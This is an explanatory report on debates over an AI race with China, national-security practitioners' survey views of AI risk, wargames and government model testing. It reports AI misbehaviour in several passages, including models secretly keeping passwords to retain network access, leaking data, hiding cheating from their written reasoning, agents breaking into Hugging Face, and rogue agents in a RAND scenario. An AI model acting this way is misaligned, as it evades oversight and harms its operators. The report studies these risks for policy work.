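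Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, replied the same month in an essay that called the strategy a delusion. He argued that both sides lose a race to build AI that nobody can control as soon as either one finishes, whereas the winner of an arms race ends up better off than the loser. He thought researchers were closer to building AGI than to controlling it, so the democracies' lead would only determine where the disaster began. He wanted countries to develop "tool AI" instead, meaning powerful but controllable systems built for particular purposes. Each government would have its own reasons to forbid uncontrollable systems at home, much as it regulates medicines or aircraft.

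Amodei and Tegmark both feared advanced AI and preferred democracy to dictatorship. They disagreed mainly about whether whoever led the race could solve the control problem before rivals caught up. Tegmark's proposal has its own weakness, because a company may be able to combine controllable tools into something close to AGI, and a government would have to notice this in time. Amodei's position has also changed, and by September 2026 he was calling on the industry to pace its work.

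In January 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong model, Amodei wrote that keeping millions of chips from China would create a unipolar world, at least for a time. A student of international relations was struck by how casually he said this, since scholars have argued for decades about whether a world with one dominant power is peaceful. Other states may band together against the leader, and a leader whose advantage is temporary may feel it has to use force while it can.

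The same critic doubted that better technology wins most wars. The United States had overwhelming superiority in Afghanistan and still withdrew, because it was fighting a limited war that was worth only a limited effort. The critic also thought that people had reacted to DeepSeek by worrying that the company was Chinese, and had missed a chance to establish a norm against releasing the most dangerous models for anyone to download. The critic did not want the United States to stop competing, saw export controls as compatible with cooperation, and admitted being unsure what should replace the race.

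Palladium's *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* raises a related problem for Amodei. If China believes the West intends to dominate it with AI, it may act first.

### The case against racing

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that a race could end with the United States being overtaken, going to war, or losing control of its AI.

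They say least about being overtaken. At most one country can win, and it may not be the United States. Spies might also steal any lead the United States gained. But this risk is a weak reason not to race, because a country that fears being overtaken will usually want to go faster. It counts against racing only if American efforts would provoke a Chinese effort that would not otherwise happen, so the argument depends heavily on what China is doing now.

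The danger of war comes partly from automation. A weaker nuclear power that is losing ground may be tempted to let a machine decide when to launch. The Soviet Union's "dead hand" system is a precedent. AI is also harder to count than missiles or aircraft, so each side could enter a crisis believing it was stronger. One side might not know that hackers had already compromised its forces.

A government might also attack to stop a rival from completing superintelligence, though Rendall and colleagues give good reasons to doubt this. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine one nuclear power attacking another over research that looks harmless. They think the danger would rise if everyone could see a rival's AI rapidly improving itself. In the Cuban missile crisis, after all, the United States risked nuclear war rather than accept a shift in power. A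 race would also increase tension over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

Rendall and colleagues think specialists in international relations overlook the last danger, losing control. Racing would leave less time for alignment research, encourage secrecy, and make it harder for Chinese and American researchers to work together. One reckless developer might also be enough to cause a loss of control. A 2020 survey found 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, and several of the people behind them dismissed safety concerns. Philosophers use the term "unilateralist's curse" for situations where many groups can each take a dangerous step. The most optimistic group will probably take it first, even if all the others judge the risk correctly.

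However, concern about reckless developers could also lead someone to conclude that a cautious country should stay ahead of them, which is roughly what Aschenbrenner recommends. American restraint would remove one large and fast competitor, but it would do nothing to stop the least careful group elsewhere.

Rendall and colleagues answer that Aschenbrenner assumes too much. The United States would have to reach superintelligence without provoking an attack, and then either intimidate China into accepting American safety rules or disarm it with tolerable losses. The United States would also have to want such rules, and Rendall and colleagues see little sign that the Trump administration cares whether superintelligence would be aligned. They add that an American monopoly could help a would-be dictator at home.

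These critics would rather see the United States share its safety research, as it told the Soviet Union about locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. No country gains if its rival loses control of a superintelligence. However, models by Stafford and colleagues suggest that a partial improvement in safety could lead both sides to deploy systems they had been holding back.

### Whether China is racing

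Rendall and colleagues conclude that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. They say that neither the United States nor China has imposed the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and that China does not talk or behave, at least in public, as though it were trying to reach superintelligence first. They quote Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that "US-associated actors" constructed and promoted nearly all of the story that China is racing.

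The best public evidence for this view concerns Chinese plans and spending. Transformer reports that China's main blueprint for AI, the AI+ Initiative, does not mention AGI or superintelligence. It aims to spread AI through the economy and to help with problems such as an ageing population. The five-year plan that China published in March 2026 does mention AGI, but commits the country only to "explore development paths" towards it. China's top economic planning body compares AI to the steam engine and electricity. The government has also made no concerted effort to pool the country's computing power, which Transformer considers necessary for a serious state AGI project.

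Private investment is modest too. Zhipu AI, one of China's leading developers, had raised about $2 billion in all, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. Some prominent Chinese scientists doubt that larger language models will lead to AGI, and think AI must first learn to act in the physical world.

There is evidence on the other side. In 2017 China set a goal of becoming a world leader in AI by 2030. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. Rendall and colleagues themselves cite an NBC News report from October 2025 that people in China were starting to talk about superintelligence. Harvard International Review's *A Race to Extinction* states that many politicians and defence planners in both countries expect the winner to dominate the world. If true, this would matter more than any official plan, but such a general claim needs support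 from documents or interviews.

In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a programme like the Manhattan Project, "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. This shows that an official American body wanted to race, but not that China was racing, and a Chinese planner could reasonably cite it as evidence about the United States. American policy has been inconsistent. The government has let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions, and Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the idea of imminent AGI a harmful distraction.

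On balance, the public evidence supports Rendall and colleagues' claim as worded. It gives much weaker support to the stronger claim that China would hold back if the United States did. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that betting everything on computing power would make no sense for Chinese laboratories, which have fewer advanced chips and less money. China may therefore be holding back because it lacks the chips and money to race. In that case, its priorities could change once it had enough chips, and supporters of export controls could cite its restraint as proof that the controls work.

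Public documents would also look much the same if a secret programme existed. Such a programme would be hard to hide for long, though, because it would need enormous data centres and a large share of China's best chips. The people who say China isn't racing rely on one another to some extent. Rendall and colleagues draw on Ó hÉigeartaigh, and the Transformer article is largely based on a paper its author wrote with him.

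### Military AI that armies already use

Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute think talk of a race has done a different kind of damage. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, they argue that AI companies and safety organisations have adopted the vocabulary of safety engineering but not its standards, so armed forces may accept AI systems that would fail that field's established tests.

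They take those standards from Chauncey Starr, who worked on the Manhattan Project and later pioneered the analysis of nuclear risks. Starr thought engineers should estimate a risk and society should decide whether to accept it. For nuclear power, he proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year for every million people. Engineers can test a design against a number like that. Safety equipment, for example, has four grades of reliability. The strictest allows at most one failure in every 10,000 times the equipment is needed, and the loosest allows one in ten.

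A traditional safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. Khlaaf and Myers West object that Google DeepMind's framework uses safety cases to set a target, whereas engineers use them to show that a system meets one. Companies also promise to show that a model will not cause a "large-scale catastrophe", but do not say how many deaths would count as one or what probability they would accept. In cybersecurity, "red-teaming" means staging an attack to see whether an organisation notices and responds, but AI companies use the term for attempts to get harmful answers out of a model. Those attempts reveal little about whether the model can reliably identify a tank.

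Khlaaf and Myers West's main example of the danger is Gaza, where Israeli forces have used general-purpose models to transcribe and translate intercepted Arabic. Such models are known to be inaccurate in Arabic, and their errors can carry over into Lavender and other systems that help select targets. Another program estimated how many civilians an attack would harm by counting mobile phones in the area. It missed anyone whose phone was off and children who had no phone.

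This is strong evidence that armies use AI without testing it well enough, but weak evidence that safety researchers are to blame. Khlaaf and Myers West explain how the new vocabulary could mislead an official approving a system, but they do not identify an official it misled or show that Israel relied on anyone's safety case when it chose its targeting systems. Their account also barely distinguishes AI companies from independent safety organisations, although only the companies have models to sell to armed forces. And when Vice President JD Vance dismissed "hand-wringing about safety" in 2025, he rejected the vocabulary instead of using it to deflect criticism. Khlaaf and Myers West reply that he could do so because people no longer associated the word "safety" with reliable power plants.

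Their charge of neglect is more convincing. Google DeepMind's researchers mention military AI only among the mistakes they exclude from their scope, and companies' pre-release tests do not assess whether a model is fit to help choose targets. Nature's *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* makes a similar complaint and adds that an arms race in military AI is already under way, whereas Khlaaf and Myers West call the AI arms race "purported". The two are probably describing different things, since armies can compete to buy weapons even if nobody is racing to AGI.

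Safety researchers have a reasonable defense of their methods. A traditional safety case needs a defined use, and a general-purpose model has none when its developer releases it. Developers therefore test what the model could do in the worst case, such as help someone make a pathogen. This reasoning justifies the tests as a check on misuse, but not as proof that a model works in battle. An army would still have to test the model for the job, as it would any other equipment.

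They can also say that the risks no longer look so speculative. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face more than a year after Khlaaf and Myers West wrote. Some safety organisations have also paid attention to weapons. The Center for AI Safety, for instance, has warned that autonomous weapons could make war more likely, because leaders would no longer have to worry about their own soldiers dying. Many of the strongest opponents of racing, including Tegmark, come from the safety community.

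### Whether both criticisms can be right

The strategists' criticism and this one can both be right, since the field can include people who ignore China and people who talk about little else. Both criticisms can even apply to the same person. Someone who invokes a Chinese race to AGI without having read a Chinese plan is paying too little attention to geopolitics and spreading a harmful account of it. Critics on both sides could agree that the field needs more people who read Chinese and understand how Beijing makes decisions.

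But they would want those people's findings to support different policies, and several factual disagreements stand in the way.

One question is how long a lead lasts. Abiri reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two per cent in thirteen months. If leads disappear that fast, a country gains little by giving up safety rules to get one. Aschenbrenner would reply that secrecy and export controls could preserve a lead. Abiri's figures come from 2025 and measure performance on tests. Even when two models have similar scores, one owner may be able to run more copies because it has more chips.

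In the collection by Perry World House and RAND, Brundage and Kreps disagree about whether danger comes mainly from speed or from uncertainty. If Kreps is right that it comes mainly from uncertainty, slowing down could prolong the most dangerous years.

The critics also disagree about how Beijing would respond to American restraint, and Beijing's present behaviour is only a partial guide. A government might learn more by making a small, reversible concession and watching how Beijing responds.

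The difficulty of controlling advanced AI may matter more than any of these. Tegmark thinks control could be so hard that winning would be worthless, as do Rendall and his colleagues. Aschenbrenner thinks it is hard but that a comfortable lead would provide enough time. A president cannot determine who is right from intelligence about China, because the answer depends on how the systems behave and how quickly alignment research progresses.

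## What national-security practitioners think of these risks

Few people in the national-security community publish essays on superintelligence. The best evidence of what the rest think is a survey of 111 American practitioners that Tkeshelashvili and colleagues ran from 30 April to 15 July 2026. The answers don't fit the stereotype that the defence establishment worries about China and dismisses runaway AI as science fiction.

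### Who answered

The Institute for Security and Technology sent 350 invitations to a survey of more than 70 questions, first through its professional networks and then to people participants suggested. It offered $150 to anyone who finished. Of the 111 people who did, 87 per cent had worked for the US government, for a median of ten years. They included former under secretaries, retired generals, diplomats and intelligence officials.

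Respondents answered most questions by choosing from a list, ranking options or rating them on a scale. They gave forecasts as probabilities or years. Those with relevant expertise could also answer sections on cybersecurity, nuclear weapons, and chemical and biological weapons.

The sample doesn't represent the national-security community as a whole. All respondents were based in the United States, and 93 per cent had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy. A submarine captain or a Russia analyst who seldom thinks about AI would probably not have been invited. About two-thirds of the people invited did not complete the survey, and those who did may have been unusually worried or interested. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits.

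Tegmark's Future of Life Institute, which supported the survey as a partner, published a statement in October 2025 calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. The Institute for Security and Technology says its supporters do not determine its conclusions. But the survey used the safety community's terms, and respondents who might never have mentioned human extinction had to put a probability on it. Everyone also saw the answer options in the same order, which may have favoured those near the top.

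The survey shows how experienced officials with an interest in AI respond to the safety community's questions, but not how many officials raise those questions unprompted or how their Chinese counterparts would answer them.

### What they fear

When respondents ranked the top three threats that AI poses to US national security, 72 per cent included adversarial misuse, such as AI-enabled biological or cyber weapons. Automated disinformation came next at 51 per cent. Security flaws in AI systems and people gradually ceding agency to AI were each included by 39 per cent.

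AI companies also test for misuse, but they and defence officials may partly mean different things by the word. To a defence official, an adversary is often a state. The 72 per cent who chose "adversarial misuse" could include both people thinking of Chinese military hackers and people thinking of a lone terrorist, so the figure may include a good deal of geopolitical worry.

Of the respondents, 54 per cent expected AI to increase the risk of escalation between the United States and China, and only 7 per cent expected it to reduce that risk. The danger of military AI they ranked highest was that it would speed up decisions too much for human commanders to keep up. Weapons that kill without human authorisation ranked second, followed by adversaries' AI eroding American technological superiority.

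Most of the 42 people who answered the nuclear section feared errors as well as structural risks such as too little time for decisions. Sixty-two per cent put false or ambiguous AI-assisted warnings among their top three risks, and the same share chose automation bias (the tendency to trust a machine's recommendation too readily) under time pressure. In their written comments, they worried more about accidental nuclear use than about a deliberate attack.

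Respondents also took loss of control seriously. Their median estimate was a 33 per cent chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years, and 87 per cent of them put the chance at 10 per cent or more. The estimates varied widely, with the middle half running from 15 to 75 per cent. *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), a press release about the survey from the Institute for Security and Technology, misreports the median as 33 per cent of respondents expecting loss of control.

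It is unclear what kind of failure respondents had in mind. The press release describes an irreversible loss of control. Yet only 26 per cent of respondents saw at least a 10 per cent chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10 million people by 2050, and most put the chance of extinction within 50 years below 1 per cent. Many must have either expected a loss of control to do limited harm or counted fairly minor failures as loss of control.

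They also expected powerful AI soon. Their median forecast for AGI was 2032, and for superintelligence it was 2038, though twenty people said AGI would never lead to superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which AI researchers gave even odds of AI outperforming people at nearly all tasks by 2047. The definitions differ and forecasts have shortened since then, but the practitioners' forecasts were hardly later than the experts'. Some practitioners objected to the concept of AGI, which they considered useless for policy or a way for companies to attract investment.

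None of the 42 people who answered the survey's cybersecurity section was highly confident that operators could regain control of an AI system that had exceeded its limits in cyberspace. Nearly half said it would depend entirely on how the system was built. The survey closed just before the public learned that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, so the answers might be gloomier now.

### How much risk they would accept

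Tkeshelashvili and colleagues also asked how much risk of catastrophe society should accept for the economic and strategic benefits of leading in AI. The largest group, 35 per cent, set the limit below 1 per cent. Another 26 per cent would accept a risk of 5 per cent or more, including 12 per cent who would accept 20 per cent or more. About a quarter were too uncertain to name a limit. Hendrycks and his co-authors fear that officials might take large risks to avoid falling behind. Based on these answers, that fear applies to some respondents but not to most.

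The survey's best-known result is that 61 per cent considered the actual risk of catastrophe at least as high as the risk they would accept. That is 61 per cent of the 56 people, about half the sample, who gave definite answers to both questions. The published percentages imply that 25 of them put the actual risk in a higher range than their limit, nine put both in the same range, and 22 put the risk in a lower range. Since the answers were ranges, the nine may think the risk is slightly above or below their limit. The press release attributes this view to "a majority of national security experts", but only 34 of the 111 respondents expressed it. Even so, it is remarkable that 25 people with this background think their country is running a greater risk of mass death than it should.

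On a scale from speed to safety, 38 per cent of the practitioners chose a balance, 32 per cent leaned towards safety and 29 per cent leaned towards speed. Strong preferences were less common, with 12 per cent strongly favouring safety and 2 per cent strongly favouring speed. Only 10 per cent chose to prioritise AI systems that are both general-purpose and highly autonomous, which is roughly what the leading companies are trying to build.

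Respondents agreed most about nuclear weapons, with 96 per cent saying that people should make any decision to use them and 89 per cent opposing letting AI control nuclear command systems autonomously. A smaller majority, 56 per cent, supported a ban on lethal weapons that act without human authorisation. Two-thirds were concerned about the lack of international norms for military AI, and 61 per cent wanted the United States to pursue arms control agreements on AI-enabled weapons.

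Of six ways to reduce catastrophic risk, practitioners rated model testing the most effective and international coordination the least, with only 44 per cent expressing confidence in coordination. It is still reasonable for them to support arms control, because an agreement with a small chance of working may be worth trying. But their doubts suggest that this support could fade if a treaty demanded real sacrifices.

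### Safety as a military requirement

Defence analysts have been restating the safety community's concerns in their own terms for several years. CNAS's *Catalyzing Crisis* (2024) separated catastrophic risks from existential ones by how well states could cope. A catastrophe demands the highest level of response from a state and at first overwhelms it, while an existential disaster would overwhelm every state and permanently end civilisation. This distinction let officials plan for an AI-assisted pandemic or an accidental exchange of strikes without taking a position on human extinction.

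CNAS grouped the causes of catastrophe under four headings: new capabilities, technical failures, the use of AI inside complex systems, and the conditions in which people develop it. It placed misalignment and loss of control under technical failures, and listed commercial and geopolitical competition with weak safety cultures under conditions of development. The scheme covered the main concerns of both strategists and safety researchers.

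The CNAS report's most geopolitical claim was that AI catastrophes were especially likely to originate in China, because the Communist Party was speeding up AI development, had handled past crises badly, and censored news of accidents. These are good reasons to worry about an accident in China, and particularly about learning of it late. But whether China is riskier than the United States also depends on who runs the most capable and autonomous systems, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 belonged to an American company. The break-in was not a catastrophe by CNAS's definition, so it doesn't refute the claim, but it does show how an American lead in AI can create risks that originate in the United States.

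By March 2026, CNAS had moved from explaining the risks to warning about specific failures. Its *Off Target* (2026) distinguishes misalignment from ordinary unreliability, which armed forces have long dealt with. In 1991, for example, a timing error stopped a Patriot battery from intercepting an Iraqi missile, and 28 American soldiers died. Engineers can trace such an error through the code and correct it, but they cannot do this with a neural network, which learns its behaviour from data and may have trillions of parameters.

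A misaligned system has learned the wrong objective, so making it more capable can make matters worse. If a targeting system has learned to look for the wrong things, a more capable version will find more of them. Tests may not reveal the problem, because a system with the wrong objective can still behave correctly under test conditions. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent to reach a coin that was always at the right-hand end of an obstacle course. When they moved the coin, the agent went past it and kept going right.

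A military planning system could fail in much the same way. Suppose its developers train it on simulated battles in which the enemy never has nuclear weapons, and reward it for winning quickly. It might learn to strike the enemy's command posts at the start of every battle. Its plans would look excellent until officers used the system in a crisis with a nuclear power, which could mistake such a strike for an attempt to disable its deterrent. CNAS warns more generally about systems that learn to win tactically without regard to escalation.

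War also makes misalignment more likely to appear, since conditions change quickly and enemies try to deceive the system. Developers often train models to be helpful, honest and harmless, but armed forces need systems that can keep secrets, deceive an enemy and help to use force. A model would have to do these things when authorised and only then. According to CNAS, models that fail at this might leak information in a misguided attempt at whistleblowing, or secretly store passwords to keep their access to a network.

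The government could make the problem worse by buying models carelessly. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, which sometimes reveals a plan to cheat. If officials reject every model whose reasoning contains such a plan, developers have an incentive to train models not to write it down, and the models may go on cheating. CNAS recommends exercises that assume a model is working against its operators. A team would get the same access the model would have, for instance to emails and code, and try to do harm without being caught. CNAS also suggests buying from at least two developers, so that one company's model can check another's.

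All of this would help the armed forces to use AI with more confidence. In January 2026 the Pentagon adopted a strategy which states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". CNAS considers this urgency appropriate. It argues for alignment on the grounds that AI will soon be clever enough for most military jobs, so the advantage will go to the side that can trust its systems. This may not reassure safety researchers who want to slow AI down. A somewhat more trustworthy system could also lead generals to delegate too much, which would be another case of risk compensation.

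*Off Target* is also weak evidence that defence analysts reached these views independently. Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work, paid for it, and one of its three authors had previously managed production of the Center for AI Safety's textbook.

### Rehearsing a crisis

RAND, whose work on AGI also receives money from safety funders, has studied what officials might do if the risks became real. Its "Day After AGI" exercises simulate a meeting of the Principals Committee, the senior officials who advise the US president on national security. Ten to 16 people meet for two hours, with a facilitator playing the national security adviser. They hear about a crisis 12 to 18 months in the future, recommend a response, and then learn how the crisis develops. Girven, who works on the series, reported 52 runs of nine scenarios in roughly its first year, and RAND's Center for the Geopolitics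 of AGI now puts the total in the hundreds.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a scenario about loss of control. Current or former officials filled 17 of the 50 places, and analysts from RAND and elsewhere filled the rest. The officials included former deputy secretaries and current staff from the defence, state, treasury and commerce departments.

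The participants first heard that a cyberattack by an unknown attacker had hit driverless cars, drones, robots, and water and power systems, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. If China was responsible, they would regard the attack as an act of war and want to stop Beijing from moving against Taiwan. If terrorists were responsible, they would want a broad coalition that might include China. If an AI system had acted by itself, they would need China's help to lock down networks before the system spread further. Their response depended on identifying the attacker, because they could not mobilise against China and work closely with it at the same time.

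They looked for measures that would make sense in any case, such as protecting critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and preparing to disable dangerous robots. A week later in the scenario, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had caused the attack and were taking over factories around the world.

By then the participants lacked most of what they needed. They had no quick way to analyse an unfamiliar AI system, and much of the necessary expertise was in private companies. They could not shut down selected machines without shutting down everything else. They wanted backup systems for finance, food and health care, and some wanted communications that the agents could not have compromised. They considered counterattacks ranging from isolating a data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, but did not know which would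 work. They also wanted a back channel to Beijing for discussing rogue AI, set up before any crisis.

The exercise shows a link between loss of control and geopolitics that separate lists of risks can miss. A government might mistake a loss of control for a Chinese attack and start a war in response, and it would be more likely to make this mistake if it already expected an attack. However, the exercise can't be used to estimate how probable such a crisis is, because the participants had to accept that it was happening.

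*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten exercises with 119 participants. In the scenario, an AI-designed virus escaped by accident and started a pandemic while states and other groups raced to obtain similar weapons. Participants also disagreed about misuse, debating whether it was better to restrict AI models or to concentrate on the people and groups who might misuse them. The first approach comes more naturally to an AI company, and the second to an intelligence agency. The participants' highest priority was better detection of outbreaks, which would help regardless of who made the virus or whether they used AI.

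### What scholars of international relations study

Rendall and colleagues argue that international relations scholars neglect advanced AI, the reverse of the charge that safety researchers neglect geopolitics. They say these scholars focus "overwhelmingly" on narrow AI, meaning systems limited to particular tasks, such as recognising missile launchers in satellite images. They consider any analysis of an AI race "drastically incomplete" if it ignores the possibility that humanity loses control to a superintelligence.

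This is an impression, not a count, and the literature that Rendall and colleagues cite shows that the neglect is not total. It includes a 2019 essay applying a realist theory of international politics to AI and global dominance, a RAND paper on preventive attacks in a race for advanced AI, and a 2026 Johns Hopkins University Press collection with a chapter on strategy for AGI. Perry World House and RAND's essays on the AGI race came out in 2025. Most of this work is recent, and think tanks produced much of it.

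Studying an AGI race also doesn't guarantee that a scholar will study loss of control. In his contribution to the RAND collection, James Fearon asked how anyone could usefully define a superintelligence that people cannot currently conceive of. Rendall and colleagues reply that a danger can be hard to conceive of without being improbable, just as viruses were hard to conceive of before modern medicine. Their reply is correct, but it doesn't tell a political scientist how to study the danger. Narrow AI is already in use, so scholars can study how armies buy it and how officers respond to its advice. Safety researchers likewise focus on misuse and misalignment partly because they can test for them.

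International relations scholars have ideas to contribute. People might fear that an advanced AI system was about to gain an advantage over them, while the system expected them to shut it down. Each side could then have a reason to strike first, even if both would rather cooperate. Rendall and colleagues identify this as a security dilemma, which scholars of war have studied for decades.

### Risks or remedies?

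National-security practitioners and the AI safety community largely agree about which dangers exist. The survey respondents worry about some dangers that company safety tests don't cover, such as rushed decisions and false warnings, but the safety community's governance researchers worry about these too.

Practitioners disagree more about which danger should take priority, and this affects what they want to do. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six exercises in which China starts a $200 billion programme to achieve AGI within 12 months. An American company then claims to have built AGI already and asks the government for help. Participants who worried more about falling behind than about threats to humanity wanted to hinder China's progress or speed up America's. Those who emphasised safety were willing to give up some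 of the American advantage to reach an understanding with China.

The participants disagreed with one another even though they had all heard the same briefing. The survey respondents were also divided over speed and safety, and the safety community is itself divided between Aschenbrenner and Tegmark. A person's profession is therefore a poor guide to which policy they will support.

Part of the disagreement is about facts. Predd and colleagues found that participants who thought the first country to build AGI would gain a lasting advantage were more willing to take steps that might destabilise relations with China. They wanted the government to be able to find out quickly whether such an advantage existed. A convincing answer could change minds in both communities.

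Officials may also disagree with the institutions they work for. The Pentagon's strategy prioritises speed over alignment, whereas only 29 per cent of the survey respondents leaned towards speed. The two are not strictly comparable, since the strategy concerns military adoption and many respondents had left government or never worked at the Pentagon. Still, official policy does not show that the people who carry it out are unworried. In their written answers, several respondents complained that the government had no independent way to test AI systems and no procedure for acting on warning signs.

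## Where the two communities work together, and where they clash

Government testing of AI systems is the most established form of cooperation between the two communities, though some of those practitioners found it lacking. Companies supply the models, safety researchers know how to examine them, and governments have information about weapons and enemies that they can't publish.

### Government testing

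Britain created its testing body in early 2023 as a taskforce with £100 million, and later turned it into the AI Safety Institute. The United States launched its own institute in November 2023. Both changed their names in 2025, during what *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) describes as a wider shift of attention from the risks of AI to its benefits.

The British institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025 and said it would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech", although in 2023 it had promised to study bias and misinformation. The Center for AI Policy described the new remit as harms with a clear perpetrator: biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. On paper, the institute kept its work on weapons and hacking, gave crime a prominent place beside them, and dropped some social harms.

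The Center for AI Policy objected that the remit also left out malfunctions, and compared this to checking an aircraft's pilot but not the aircraft. A model that fails while running a power grid does damage even though nobody intended harm. This is a fair criticism of the announcement, but the Center made it within days, before it could know which tests the institute's staff would keep running. Dropping bias from the remit may also harm security, as the Israeli army's use of models that are weak in Arabic suggests.

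A few months later, the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It kept testing models under voluntary agreements with companies, but it also took on the job of protecting American technology from "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. Trade negotiators normally do that work, and testing models doesn't help with it.

Kraus reports that some Republicans take "AI safety" as a euphemism for left-wing social policy, and that the Trump administration wanted to remove misinformation, diversity and climate change from the government's guidance on AI risk. A new name may therefore have protected the tests that defence officials cared about. Sasha Baker, OpenAI's head of national security policy, gives this reading some support in *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security*, a summer 2026 podcast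 from Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute. She has dealt with two administrations for OpenAI and says the substance of the conversations has hardly changed, because much of what people mean by safety is national-security risk, such as cyber or biological attacks.

CAISI has had little money for this work. The Federation of American Scientists' policy memo *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* credits it with rigorous tests on a budget of $10 million a year in mid-2025. The memo calls this about a tenth of the British institute's budget, but the figure it uses for Britain, about $125 million, is initial funding that may have had to last several years.

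More ambitious tests would need secure computers. Some tests require a copy of the model's weights, and some use secret data about the design of nuclear weapons, so a computer holding both would be an obvious target for foreign spies. The memo cites an estimate that 128 to 512 advanced chips would be enough, compared with the 16,000 that Meta used to train Llama 3.1. The building would have to withstand attacks by other states, and planning such a building takes years. The memo puts the cost of a stronger centre at $155 million to $275 million to set up and $67 million to $155 million a year to run.

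By the summer of 2026, the administration was asking for much more testing. Tarun Chhabra, Baker's counterpart at Anthropic, said on the podcast that officials wanted to test models before release, test the safeguards on models open to the public, and have a say in who could use the most dangerous ones. The host, Colin Kahl, mentioned a suggestion that this was effectively turning into a licensing system.

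The government also showed that it could take a model off the market. Hersman (2026), in *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, recounts that on 12 June the government made Anthropic withdraw Mythos 5, a model with unusual hacking ability, and Fable 5, a version with more safeguards. Anthropic disputed the decision and said the trigger was a narrow jailbreak, a trick that gets around a model's safeguards in limited circumstances. Anthropic restored access on 30 June after the two sides reached an agreement. No nonprofit could have forced such a withdrawal. But the government and Anthropic had no shared assessment of how serious the flaw was, and Hersman calls the process a "pickup game" in which they made up the rules as they went along.

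Officials still depend on the companies they are supposed to check. Baker would like roughly ten times as much technical expertise in government. Chhabra said officials had asked Anthropic for a lot of advice on how the new system should work. That is sensible, since Anthropic knows its models best, but it also lets a company influence the tests it will have to pass. Google has proposed an independent auditor funded by industry, which might attract better staff but would leave companies paying for their own inspection. Chhabra thinks the government will want to run some tests of its own anyway, partly to check an auditor's work.

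### Threat information

Philip Zelikow, a historian who led a study of the response to COVID-19, argued in a Hoover Institution interview in early 2025 that testing a company's product shows what that product can do, but an enemy might build something different. A hostile state could design a model to do harm and train it on data that private companies never use, such as satellite telemetry. Zelikow wants governments to study such threats in secret and develop countermeasures. He thinks they may have to create some of the dangers themselves, much as a scientist needs a virus to make a vaccine.

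Zelikow and his co-authors, who included Eric Schmidt and RAND's Jason Matheny, did not know whether AI might escape human control, so they wanted the government to find out. This is a reasonable position for officials who doubt the safety community's forecasts but can't rule them out. But a secret programme to investigate the question could alarm a rival that discovered it, as could Mitre's proposed search for routes to a wonder weapon.

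Hersman proposes a more modest exchange between government and companies. A company might notice a customer asking odd questions about a pathogen but be unable to tell whether the customer is a student or part of a weapons programme. An intelligence agency may know about the programme but can't see the questions. Hersman would combine this information in an "AI Threat Fusion Center", where company staff with security clearances would work with intelligence analysts. She once directed the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, which deals with weapons of mass destruction, and now works at GovAI, so she knows both communities.

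Several think tanks have made similar proposals. According to Hersman, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy wants a "federal fusion point for AI risk information", the Center for Security and Emerging Technology wants the government to share intelligence with developers, and CNAS recommends sharing more information with the industry. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 called for partnerships with companies, but Hersman says it concentrated on cybersecurity and treated the partnerships as improvised arrangements.

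The law currently discourages companies from reporting dangers they find in their models. If a company discovers that its model can help someone build a weapon, the finding may fall under export controls, and sharing it could lead to civil or even criminal penalties, so keeping quiet is safer. Rival companies that pool information may also risk breaking competition law. Security clearances take a long time and go only to US citizens, so many people at AI companies could never see classified intelligence.

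Hersman proposes giving security clearances to a small group of experts, giving everyone else versions without the most sensitive details, and protecting companies that share information in good faith. She would start with biological threats, where no established channel exists. She would also bar regulators and the police from using the shared information against a company, and keep identifiable user records out of the system.

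Companies may not trust that protection. After the withdrawal of Mythos and Fable, a company that finds a flaw has reason to fear that reporting it will lead to another order. Hersman recognises that trust is low, so she wants companies to share in running the centre. But a promise not to punish them would depend on the officials in charge, and she wrote while the Pentagon was in court over its treatment of Anthropic.

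The Federation of American Scientists proposes that once the government learns of a danger, the head of an enlarged CAISI should be able to warn the president directly, add assessments to the president's daily intelligence briefing, and call emergency meetings of senior security officials. Warning the president directly would help only if somebody could quickly analyse the AI system involved, which participants in RAND's exercise on loss of control could not do.

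### The Frontier Security Institute

In June 2026, the Center for AI Safety founded the Frontier Security Institute in Washington to connect AI developers with the armed forces, intelligence agencies and Congress. The Center's *CAIS Names Former xAI Leader Devin Kim President* (2026) calls the institute a "translation layer". The institute plans to work on how to secure advanced models, how military and intelligence staff test and use them, and how AI affects stability between states. Critics accuse the safety community of neglecting the last of these subjects.

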